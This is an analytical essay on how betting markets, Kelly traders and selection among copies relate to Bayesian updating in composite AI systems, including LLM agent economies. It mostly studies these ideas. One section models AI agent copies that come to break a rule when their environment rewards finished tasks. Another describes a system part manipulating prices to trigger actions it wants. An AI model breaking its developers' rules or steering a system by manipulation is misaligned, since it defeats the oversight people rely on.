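No fixed pair of weights can produce this plan. If Alice's weight is always between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake equally whatever the colour. Outside that range, the same person gets the whole cake every time. Even at exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where the robot is indifferent between two choices, either Alice or Bob can expect at most 20. If the weights start equal and then shift according to how well each person predicted the colour, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 when the robot sees red and 0.1 when it sees green, which produces the better plan. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 per cent sure, the weights would move to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would split the cake whichever colour it saw.

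*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents this result as a generalisation of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the parties have the same beliefs, P_1(o) and P_2(o) are always equal and cancel, so the weights never change, even if the parties' goals differ. The machine then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Both papers assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which is the assumption that the no-trade theorem challenges in markets. Critch suggests that Alice might give up some of her starting weight in exchange for evidence that Bob has seen and she has not. He leaves open how the parties should choose those weights, and how to stop them from misreporting their beliefs to get a better deal. Pareto optimality alone rules out very little, since even a machine that ignored Bob completely could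 satisfy it.

### When the losing party wants to renegotiate

If the robot sees red, Bob gets nothing. He may feel that he agreed to the plan because of a mistaken prediction and ask for half the cake.

Alice has no reason to agree, since she would lose 10. More generally, a plan that was Pareto-optimal at the start, with a positive weight on both parties, remains Pareto-optimal after any observation that both thought possible. It still maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, so no change can help one party without hurting the other. Alice and Bob therefore won't both agree to undo the bet, and Bob can escape it only by breaking the agreement, for example by withdrawing his cooperation or seizing the robot.

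Bob could also argue that the plan was never as good as it looked. Alice and Bob each expected 27, a total of 54, but the plan always produces a total of 30. An equal split produces 40, or 20 each. Whatever the true probability of red, at least one of them had a true expected utility below the 20 they would have received from an equal split. Pratt and Zeckhauser acknowledge in a note that efficiency judged in advance may be a less convincing standard when people's beliefs differ. Bob's objection is strong for anyone choosing a plan on the parties' behalf. It has less force between Alice and Bob themselves, because each would have turned down the equal split based on their own beliefs.

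The practical problem is enforcement. Pratt and Zeckhauser recommend agreeing on the terms of such bets before any results arrive, provided that the bets are enforceable. Critch and Russell say that the plan's benefits depend on the parties' willingness to honour it after the bets have been settled. They leave to future work the case in which the parties keep some control over the machine. A court can enforce a contract between two companies, but nations sharing a powerful AI system, the case that motivates Critch's work, may have no court that they will all obey. They could build the machine so that none of them could change its plan, but then they could not correct their mistakes.

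The temptation to break the agreement also grows as observations accumulate. Suppose one party always gives an event a probability of 0.9, the other always gives it 0.5, and it occurs 18 times in 20. If the weights started equal, the second party's weight falls to about 0.0006. Adopting the other party's forecasts would not restore it, because the weights stop changing when the predictions agree. A nation or business partner with so little weight may still be able to do a great deal of damage, unlike a bankrupt trader.

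One remedy is to guarantee the loser enough to make keeping the agreement worthwhile. Suppose a quarter of the cake is worth 10, three quarters is worth 25, and either person could secure 10 by breaking the agreement. The robot could give three quarters to whoever predicted the colour correctly and a quarter to the other. Each person would then expect 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5. This is less than the 27 they would expect if they could trust each other completely, but more than the 20 from an equal split.

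## Learning systems built from trading or competing programs

Parties who share a machine can agree in advance how much each one's goals will count. In some learning programs, the parts instead gain or lose influence automatically, as they win or lose money or as their copies become more or less numerous. Only some of these programs update by Bayes' rule, even among those whose parts trade in a market.

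### Markets of trained classifiers

A classifier is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible labels for an input, such as whether a scan shows a swollen lymph node. In *An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification*, Barbu and Lay (2011) combine many classifiers by letting them trade contracts on each label. In the simplest version, each classifier stakes a fraction λ of its budget, divided among the labels in proportion to its probabilities. The price of each label's contract is the budget-weighted average of the classifiers' probabilities for that label. After the true label is revealed, the classifiers' budgets change exactly as the wealth of fractional Kelly traders does. With λ = 1, the budgets update by Bayes' rule.

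Bayes' rule eventually moves the money to the best single classifier, which may be the wrong aim because classifiers often make different mistakes. Suppose A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on 55 of 100 training examples and 0.3 on the other 45, while B gives it 0.3 on the 55 and 0.9 on the 45. If they start with equal budgets, A ends with 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as much money as B. The price then matches A's forecast and has an average log loss of 0.600. If A had kept 60 per cent of the money and B 40 per cent, the average loss would have been 0.506.

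*Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, Millin and Geras, 2012) gives a betting scheme that finds these proportions. Each trader divides its money equally among all the training examples and bets on every one before seeing any labels. Its new share of the total money is the average of the posterior weights it would have had after each example alone. In the example, A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.525 after one pass through the data and approaches 0.6 after many. Statisticians use the same update to fit the weights of a mixture.

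Barbu and Lay prove a similar result for their market. When stakes are small and the market goes through the training data repeatedly, the budgets move towards the mixture that makes the training labels most probable. Repeated passes would make a Bayesian count the same evidence more than once, but they are harmless in principle here because the budgets are weights for combining classifiers, not probabilities that each classifier is right.

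Their experiments isolate the effect of moving money by comparing the trained market with a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees and is equivalent to the same market with equal budgets. Training the budgets significantly reduced the error rate on 22 of 31 datasets and never significantly increased it. The reduction was less than one percentage point on 24 of the 31. *The Artificial Regression Market* (2012) extended the method from predicting labels to predicting real numbers, with a contract for every possible value.

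Storkey and colleagues also varied the traders' attitudes to risk. They built markets from the 20 trees of a random forest and gave each tree a random relative risk aversion above 1. These markets gave the correct labels higher probabilities than random forests did on all seven datasets, and also beat markets of traders with logarithmic utility. On a letter-recognition dataset, changing the traders' utility function helped more than redistributing money among them, probably because the trees were about equally good. When such traders bet on one example at a time, Bayes' rule updates each trader's share of the money using a blend of the trader's belief and the price, so the shares are posterior weights for the blends rather than for the traders' own beliefs.

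A market can also combine specialists as separate sources of evidence instead of rival hypotheses. *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) describes traders with constant absolute risk aversion, some of whom state their beliefs relative to the price. Suppose one trader gives an event a probability of 0.5. Two others have each seen separate evidence that is four times as likely if the event will occur as if it won't, so each believes the odds are four times the market odds. If all three are equally averse to risk, the market clears at odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. This combines the evidence correctly, unlike a Kelly market's average of separate beliefs. But wealth has no effect on this price, so the market doesn't learn which specialists are reliable. The paper leaves learning to later work.

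### Agents that buy the right to act

In the 1990s, Eric Baum used a market to choose actions rather than to make forecasts. His Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, contained simple rules that competed for the right to act. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rules with language-model agents. Each agent has a condition for when to act, instructions for what to do, some money and a fixed bid.

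At every step of a task, the highest bidder among the agents whose conditions hold wins the right to act. It pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it and collects any reward from the task. Agents also pay a regular rent, and those with negative wealth are removed. New agents replace them, with instructions adapted from those of rich or bankrupt agents. A new agent bids slightly more than the best competing bid in the first auction it can enter, so it always gets at least one chance to act.

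These rules tend to select bids close to the value of an action. Suppose an action ends the task and earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. An agent that bids 0.5 for the right to take it gains 0.3 on average. A newcomer with the same instructions can bid slightly more and still profit, so bids rise towards 0.8. An agent that bids more than 0.8 eventually goes bankrupt, like a hypothesis that promises too much in the auction version of Oesterheld and colleagues' theory.

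The winning bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted one step earlier. If that agent's action leads to the position worth 0.8 nine times in ten and otherwise to a dead end, the action is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and competition pushes the bid for it towards that figure. In this way, agents that do useful work at the beginning of a task can be paid out of the reward at the end.

The argument requires a steady supply of capable newcomers, and the selection is rough. An agent makes the same bid in every position where it can act, so the bid can match only an average value. If we leave out rent, an agent that starts with a wealth of 1 and overbids by 0.1 stays in control for about ten actions. During that time, an equally capable agent with a more accurate bid earns nothing and may go bankrupt paying rent.

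The bids in this system estimate reward rather than probability, so it does not perform Bayesian updating over forecasts. It also updates an agent's wealth by adding profits, whereas Bayes' rule updates weights by multiplying them. Wealth affects which agents survive and have offspring, but the bids alone determine which one acts. An agent whose bid equals the value of its actions breaks even before rent, so the agent with the most accurate bid need not be the richest.

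Qi and colleagues used the same fixed language model for every agent in a population, so the agents differed only in their instructions. On a set of mathematics problems, a population limited to short outputs improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent correct in the best run. The average across runs was 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent scored by a single agent without this limit.

The results on financial research questions are stronger, with an average of 52.5 per cent against 45.0 for a single agent with every tool. Removing the auction lowered the average to 48.0, removing the offspring of rich agents lowered it to 33.5, and removing the agents adapted from bankrupt ones lowered it to 26.0. Rewriting the agents' instructions therefore seems to have mattered more than the auction.

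### Wealth and information among language models

A betting pool gives a more direct test of whether money moves by Bayes' rule. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, published predictions and pass marks before running such a test with copies of Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic. Three agents bet on which of eight equally likely states was true. Each state consisted of three bits, and all three agents read the same bit. One agent had a perfect sensor, and the other two had sensors that were wrong 10 and 25 per cent of the time. The agents split the pool in proportion to their bets on the true state. If each agent spreads its money across the states in proportion to its beliefs, the agents' shares of the total money follow Bayes' rule.

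After 40 rounds, the agents ranked the same by wealth as by information in four of the five runs. In the fifth, the two agents with faulty sensors tied at zero. The agent with the perfect sensor finished every run with at least 99.9 per cent of the money. This is expected under Kelly betting, because the perfect sensor adds 0.325 more per round to the logarithm of wealth than the next best sensor, which gives a typical lead of about 440,000 to 1 after 40 rounds. With such a large advantage, the best-informed agent could win even if the agents' shares of the money did not follow Bayes' rule closely along the way.

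Another market suggests that the agents did not bet in proportion to their beliefs. Two agents saw the same bit and should have finished equally rich, but they did so in only two of the four runs that gave a usable result. Qian explains that one agent would happen to bet everything on a losing state and go broke. Full Kelly traders who knew only one bit would have spread their money over the four states still possible, so neither could have gone broke.

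The agents did better when Qian asked them for probabilities and calculated how fast their wealth would grow if they bet accordingly. Differences in growth matched differences in how much the agents claimed to know, with errors of at most 0.046 per round, within the limit of 0.05. These differences are equal by definition for perfectly calibrated agents, so the match is mainly evidence that the model can state sensible probabilities in simple problems.

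Some information is available only when signals are combined. In one test, the first agent saw a coin toss and the second saw whether the coin matched an unknown bit. Neither agent could learn anything about the bit from its own signal, so averaging or multiplying their forecasts did not help, and moving money between them could not help either. A copy of the model that saw both signals gained 0.621 in log wealth, out of a possible 0.693.

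The other half of the experiment was inconclusive. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, with a reward that peaked at position 12 and a bonus at position 0. The theory predicted that the average position would change smoothly with the payoffs if the agents stayed spread out. They bunched together in all 72 runs, so none of the nine payoff combinations tested this prediction. When the bonus was larger than the peak reward, every agent went to position 0. In one combination where the two were closer, seven runs ended near position 12 and one near position 0.

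All these results come from one model in small populations. Qian also had to repeat the market test with a new output format, because the program could read only 36 per cent of the agents' answers in the first attempt.

### Selection among copies

Programs can also gain influence by leaving copies. Let x_i be the share of a population that follows policy i, and let g_i be the average number of copies that each follower leaves. The share in the next generation is

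x_i g_i/Σ x_j g_j.

Biologists call this the replicator equation. It has the same form as Bayes' rule, with population shares as prior weights and offspring numbers as likelihoods. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites Harper (2009) and Shalizi (2009) for this interpretation.

Brennan and colleagues work out a case in which the likelihoods are proportional to real probabilities. Copies of an AI agent must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that chose the rewarded action leaves m copies, and the others leave none.

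A lineage is a group of copies with the same fixed policy, under which a fraction f of them finish the task. It grows by a factor of mf if the environment rewards the task and m(1 − f) if it rewards the rule. After n generations, k of which rewarded the task, the lineage has grown by a factor of

mⁿ f^k (1 − f)^(n−k).

Dividing by the total for all lineages cancels mⁿ, so each lineage's share is the posterior weight of the hypothesis that the environment rewards the task with probability f.

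If the policies start with a Beta(α, β) distribution, selection changes it to Beta(α + k, β + n − k). The fraction of the whole population that finishes the task becomes

(α + k)/(α + β + n).

If policies start out spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the task is rewarded in eight of ten generations, this is 9/12, or 0.75. A single agent that counted rewards would reach the same figure, although no copy in this population has learned anything. The population is also a universal portfolio, with copies in place of money.

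If the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time, the fastest-growing lineage is the one whose copies each finish the task with probability f = 0.8, as a Kelly bettor would stake 80 per cent of their wealth on that outcome. Each copy chooses the rewarded action only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a copy that always finishes the task. But a lineage whose copies all finish the task dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule.

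Selection changes the proportions of existing policies but cannot create new ones, so Brennan and colleagues note that it may never reach the policy with the highest growth. If the only lineages have f = 0.6 and f = 0.9, the population ends at 0.9, the value with the smaller KL divergence from the truth, as the price would in a Kelly market.

Mutation can keep policies in the population or add new ones. If a fixed fraction of copies switch to a policy chosen at random from a fixed list, the update becomes fixed share. In *Economy of Minds*, the language model writes instructions that were not on any earlier list, so the system can find new policies, but no fixed prior covers them.

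The exact match with Bayesian forecasting also depends on the all-or-nothing rewards. Suppose that when the environment rewards the rule, copies that finish the task leave a tenth as many copies as obedient ones, instead of none. Raising f then adds growth unrelated to accuracy, so the best value of f rises from 0.8 to 0.889. If the environment also judged each copy independently, a lineage that always finished the task would no longer risk extinction and would grow fastest. The derivation also assumes unlimited copies, but in a small population a good lineage can die out by chance.

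The population learns what its environment rewards, whether or not the people who built it intended that reward. If policies start evenly spread and the environment rewards following the rule for 100 generations, only about 1 per cent of the copies then break it. If developers then move the population to a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, half of the copies break the rule after another 100 generations.

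## Does a learning market make a composite system coherent?

The results so far suggest a general argument about any system made of parts with separate models:

1. Each part bets on its own model of the world.
2. Trade between the parts removes any combination of prices that would bring the system a sure loss.
3. Money moves by Bayes' rule to the parts that forecast well.
4. The whole system therefore behaves like a single Bayesian agent.

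Trade makes prices consistent with one another at any one time, even under weak conditions. Forecasts need much stronger conditions to change consistently from day to day, as do choices to serve a single set of goals.

### Prices that fit together

Suppose three specialists each follow one candidate in a three-way election. They give their own candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and have no opinion about the others. Each specialist is consistent, but their probabilities add up to 1.2. If each will pay a price equal to their probability for a contract that pays 1 if their candidate wins, anyone can sell them the three contracts for a total of 1.20, pay out 1 on the winner and keep 0.20.

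The seller needs no opinion about the election and no particular attitude to risk. Suppose the specialists are Kelly traders with equal wealth, and people keep selling them sets of contracts until doing so is no longer profitable. The prices then settle at 0.425, 0.332 and 0.243, which add up to 1. A fee of 0.01 per contract would weaken this result, since the prices could then add up to 1.03 before selling a set became profitable.

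Here coherence comes from trade, since no specialist started with a full set of probabilities. In the full Kelly markets described earlier, coherence was assumed. The traders already had coherent probabilities for every outcome, and the price was the average of these, which is coherent even without trade because any average of coherent probabilities is.

Logical induction assumes less about its traders, which can be inconsistent or have no probabilities, but its prices become coherent only in the limit.

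### Consistency over time

A market's prices can be consistent with one another every day and still change in a way that brings a sure loss. Suppose traders A, B and C have equal wealth, stake half the Kelly amount, and can trade contracts today on the next two events. They give each event a probability of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. The market prices the first event at 0.50 and both events occurring at 0.31, so a bet on the second event that is cancelled if the first doesn't occur costs 0.62. But if the first event occurs, wealth shifts only half as far as under Bayes' rule, and the price of the second event becomes 0.56.

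An outsider who knows this can sell the conditional bet at 0.62 and, if the first event occurs, buy it back at 0.56. If the outsider also sells 0.06 of a contract on the first event at 0.50, they gain 0.03 whatever happens, provided these trades are too small to move the prices.

If the traders bet full Kelly and had fixed models, the market would reopen at 0.62, leaving nothing to exploit. But logarithmic utility doesn't prevent exploitation if traders fail to update to their own conditional probabilities. If Talbott's bettor, who planned to move to 0.6 where Bayes' rule gives 0.5, owned all the money in a market, the market would have that bettor's prices and the same sure loss.

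Other traders could close the gap between 0.62 and 0.56 by copying the outsider, but they would have to know how the price will respond to the result, which is harder than checking whether today's prices add up to 1. Such speculation can make prices consistent over time, but the traders' wealth shares still need not be posterior weights, because whether wealth follows Bayes' rule depends on how the traders choose their stakes.

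### Coherent and wrong

A coherent market can be badly wrong. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5, and the only traders are full Kelly traders who believe 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The market's prices are coherent and the traders' wealth moves exactly by Bayes' rule, but the price never falls below 0.7. No outsider can make a certain profit. But once the price has settled at 0.7, someone who knows the true probability and bets the Kelly amount, without moving the price, increases their wealth by about 9 per cent per bet in the long run.

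In contrast, a bookmaker who buys contracts on both heads and tails of a fair coin toss for 0.51 each, where the winning contract pays 1, is certain to lose 0.02 on each pair, even though both prices are within 0.01 of the true probability.

All three traders err in the same direction, so neither moving money among them nor reducing their stakes can make the price accurate. The market needs a new trader with a better model. A newcomer who believes the probability is 0.5 and starts with a millionth as much money as the trader who believes it is 0.7 would typically catch up after about 160 events.

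### When the parts want different things

An agent has goals as well as beliefs. Economists and AI researchers often argue that a system which never wastes resources must act as if it maximises a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the system prefers. John Wentworth argues in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that markets are an exception.

His simplest example is a committee that shares a pizza and changes the topping only if both members agree. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so they keep whichever topping they have. Nobody can make money by trading with them in a cycle, because they refuse to swap either topping for the other.

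No utility function describes these choices. If the two pizzas had equal utility, a small bonus would persuade the committee to swap, but the member who would lose their topping still refuses. Wentworth shows that such a committee, with enough members, can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles.

In a market, the distribution of wealth affects which trades the group accepts. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), Nate Soares's reconstruction of a debate with Wentworth, illustrates this with two traders who have logarithmic utility. Alice puts twice as much weight on peppers as on mushrooms, and Bob does the opposite. The holdings in the dialogue don't match its stated price, but corrected figures support the same conclusion.

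Suppose Alice and Bob own 4,000 peppers and 1,000 mushrooms between them. If Alice has 90 per cent of the wealth, a mushroom trades for 2.3 peppers, so they would sell one to an outsider for 5 peppers. If Bob instead has 92 per cent of the wealth and the total goods are the same, a mushroom trades for 7.1 peppers, so they would refuse that offer.

Wentworth says that the members of a market never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, but a betting market redistributes it after every result. Suppose Alice and Bob have logarithmic utility, so they are full Kelly traders. If Alice gives a home win in a football match a probability of 0.01 and Bob gives it 0.99, a home win cuts Alice's share of their combined wealth from 90 to 8 per cent. They would then refuse the offer of 5 peppers. The process that improves a market's forecasts can therefore also change its preferences for unrelated goods.

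### Contracts between the parts

Soares replies that a market like this misses some gains that capable traders would find a way to take. For example, Alice blocks a trade in which she would lose 1 pepper and Bob would gain 2 mushrooms, and Bob blocks one in which Alice would gain 3 peppers and he would lose 2 mushrooms. If they accepted both trades, Alice would have 2 more peppers and Bob would be no worse off, so Alice could give Bob one of the peppers and both would gain.

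Wentworth came to agree. With David Lorell, he argues in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that parts with different goals have an incentive to sign contracts that turn them into a single utility maximiser. In their example, David and John share a pizza, and each can veto any change. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
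| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose David and John are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. They then receive one offer, which is pepperoni three times in four and anchovy otherwise. With both vetoes in place, they end up with mushroom an eighth of the time, pepperoni three eighths and anchovy half. David's expected utility is 2.375 and John's is 1.875.

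Before the offer, they could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one third, decided by a random draw. They would then get pepperoni half the time and anchovy half the time, which raises David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2. The random draw protects David, who would expect only 2.25 if he always gave up his veto.

If the draw removes David's veto, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as would a single agent that weighted their utilities equally. If David keeps his veto, they never swap between pepperoni and anchovy but prefer both to mushroom, and a utility function can describe these preferences too. Wentworth and Lorell argue that contracts like this are available whenever a group's preferences have gaps that no utility function can describe.

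They acknowledge that their argument assumes David and John expect the same offers. If David and John expect different offers, they can add bets to the contract. But the best contract then shifts priority to whoever predicts better, as Critch showed, so the group no longer maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Elliott Thornley disputes the post's main argument, which threatened his proposal to use gaps in preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being switched off. He argues that the vetoes fail only because the agent using them doesn't look ahead. An agent with the same gaps that did look ahead could accept anchovy in place of mushroom, expecting to swap it for pepperoni later. An agent that can't look ahead never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

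Wentworth answers that agents rarely know which offers will come. Thornley replies that they can use probabilities. If the chance of a later pepperoni offer is c, moving from mushroom to anchovy gives John an expected utility of 1 + 2c, compared with 2 for staying. He should move if c is above one half and has good reason to refuse if c is below it.

This reply works better for a single agent than for a group. When the pepperoni offer arrives, David will want to veto it because he prefers anchovy. John can safely agree to the first swap only if David has made a binding promise, the kind of contract Wentworth and Lorell describe.

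Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives Thornley's position a formal basis for single agents. Petersen proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow a planning rule that never leaves it with a result it likes less than another it could have had. Following the rule doesn't necessarily close the gaps. In the cases Petersen analyses, gaps close only if new options appear, and some always remain.

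The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects to policies of this kind. Suppose an agent with no preference between anchovy and the other two toppings has swapped pepperoni for anchovy, and can now swap anchovy for mushroom. Under Thornley's policy, the agent refuses because it earlier gave up pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom. Gustafsson holds that the agent has no reason to refuse now, because pepperoni is no longer available. This is a problem for agents that choose arbitrarily when they have no preference. David and John avoid it if they keep their vetoes, because John would block the first swap and David would block the second.

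### Hypotheses with goals

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, wants a theory that treats intelligent agents as coalitions of smaller agents. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he compares a mind's model of the world to a parliament, in which many partial models disagree but must agree enough to produce one prediction. He suggests that a goal is also a model, one that describes how an agent wants the world to be. He calls the idea "fairly inchoate" and leaves open how the models reach consensus.

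Ngo has also described Bayes' rule as a market in which every hypothesis bets all its wealth and the winners divide the pot. If no hypothesis has bet on what happens, the wealth disappears and none of them can bet again. He therefore asks how hypotheses should bet when none of them is exactly right, and when they have goals as well as beliefs.

Someone replied by pointing him to the Kelly result, which solves much of the first problem. Full Kelly traders spread their wealth across the outcomes, so the pot goes unclaimed only if every trader gave the actual outcome zero probability. An inaccurate trader who gave that outcome some probability still keeps some money.

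The Kelly result doesn't cover goals, and the person who replied asked what goals had to do with the question. The closest available answer is Critch's result for parties sharing a machine, which Ngo takes as evidence that bargaining between agents tends to lead to something like a prediction market.

Ngo doubts that the agents in a coalition should simply maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. If Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to its size, maximising the sum gives all the cake to whoever has more weight. With equal weights, the cake could go to whoever is cheaper to supply, and both might accept this in advance because each expects more than half of what they would get if they were always supplied. But Ngo argues that both would have a reason to lie about the costs, and that the loser would have a reason to break the agreement. He suggests markets for predictions, auctions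 for actions and votes for values, since he thinks these give the agents better reasons to be honest.

Critics reply that selection and good design tend to turn competing parts into components with a single purpose. A chess program, for example, can search for moves and score positions without any negotiation between its parts. This is a good argument against the claim that every capable agent must be a coalition, but a weaker one against Ngo's narrower claim that coalitions handle unfamiliar problems better when no single model is reliable. No theorem comparable to the Kelly result yet supports Ngo's claim.

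### Strategic trading, missing contracts and the cost of prices

Markets don't always reward honest betting. Large traders can gain by betting less than their beliefs would justify, and if the system's parts also have goals, they may trade to change what the system does.

Suppose a system acts whenever the price quoted by a logarithmic market maker is at least 0.50. The price is 0.45, everyone believes the probability is 0.45, and the market maker's liquidity parameter b is 100. A part that pushes the price up to 0.50 expects to lose only 0.50 on the trade, so it will do this if the action is worth more than 0.50 to it. The best safeguard is that another part can expect to gain 0.50 by pushing the price back down, but this works only if other parts can trade after the manipulator and don't want the action themselves.

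Wentworth and Lorell's argument also requires that the parts can make any contract that would benefit them all, but some of these contracts may not exist. They point out that someone could earn a fee by arranging a missing contract. This is a reasonable answer for financial markets, but the parts of an organism or a program can make only the deals that its structure allows. In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth's character says that no argument will make the pancreas and the thalamus start trading energy.

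Adding every possible contract would also create a problem, because 30 yes-or-no events would need more than a billion prices, one for each combination of results. The best answer is to accept the weaker standard of logical induction, although such a system can contain many inconsistencies that its own parts haven't found.
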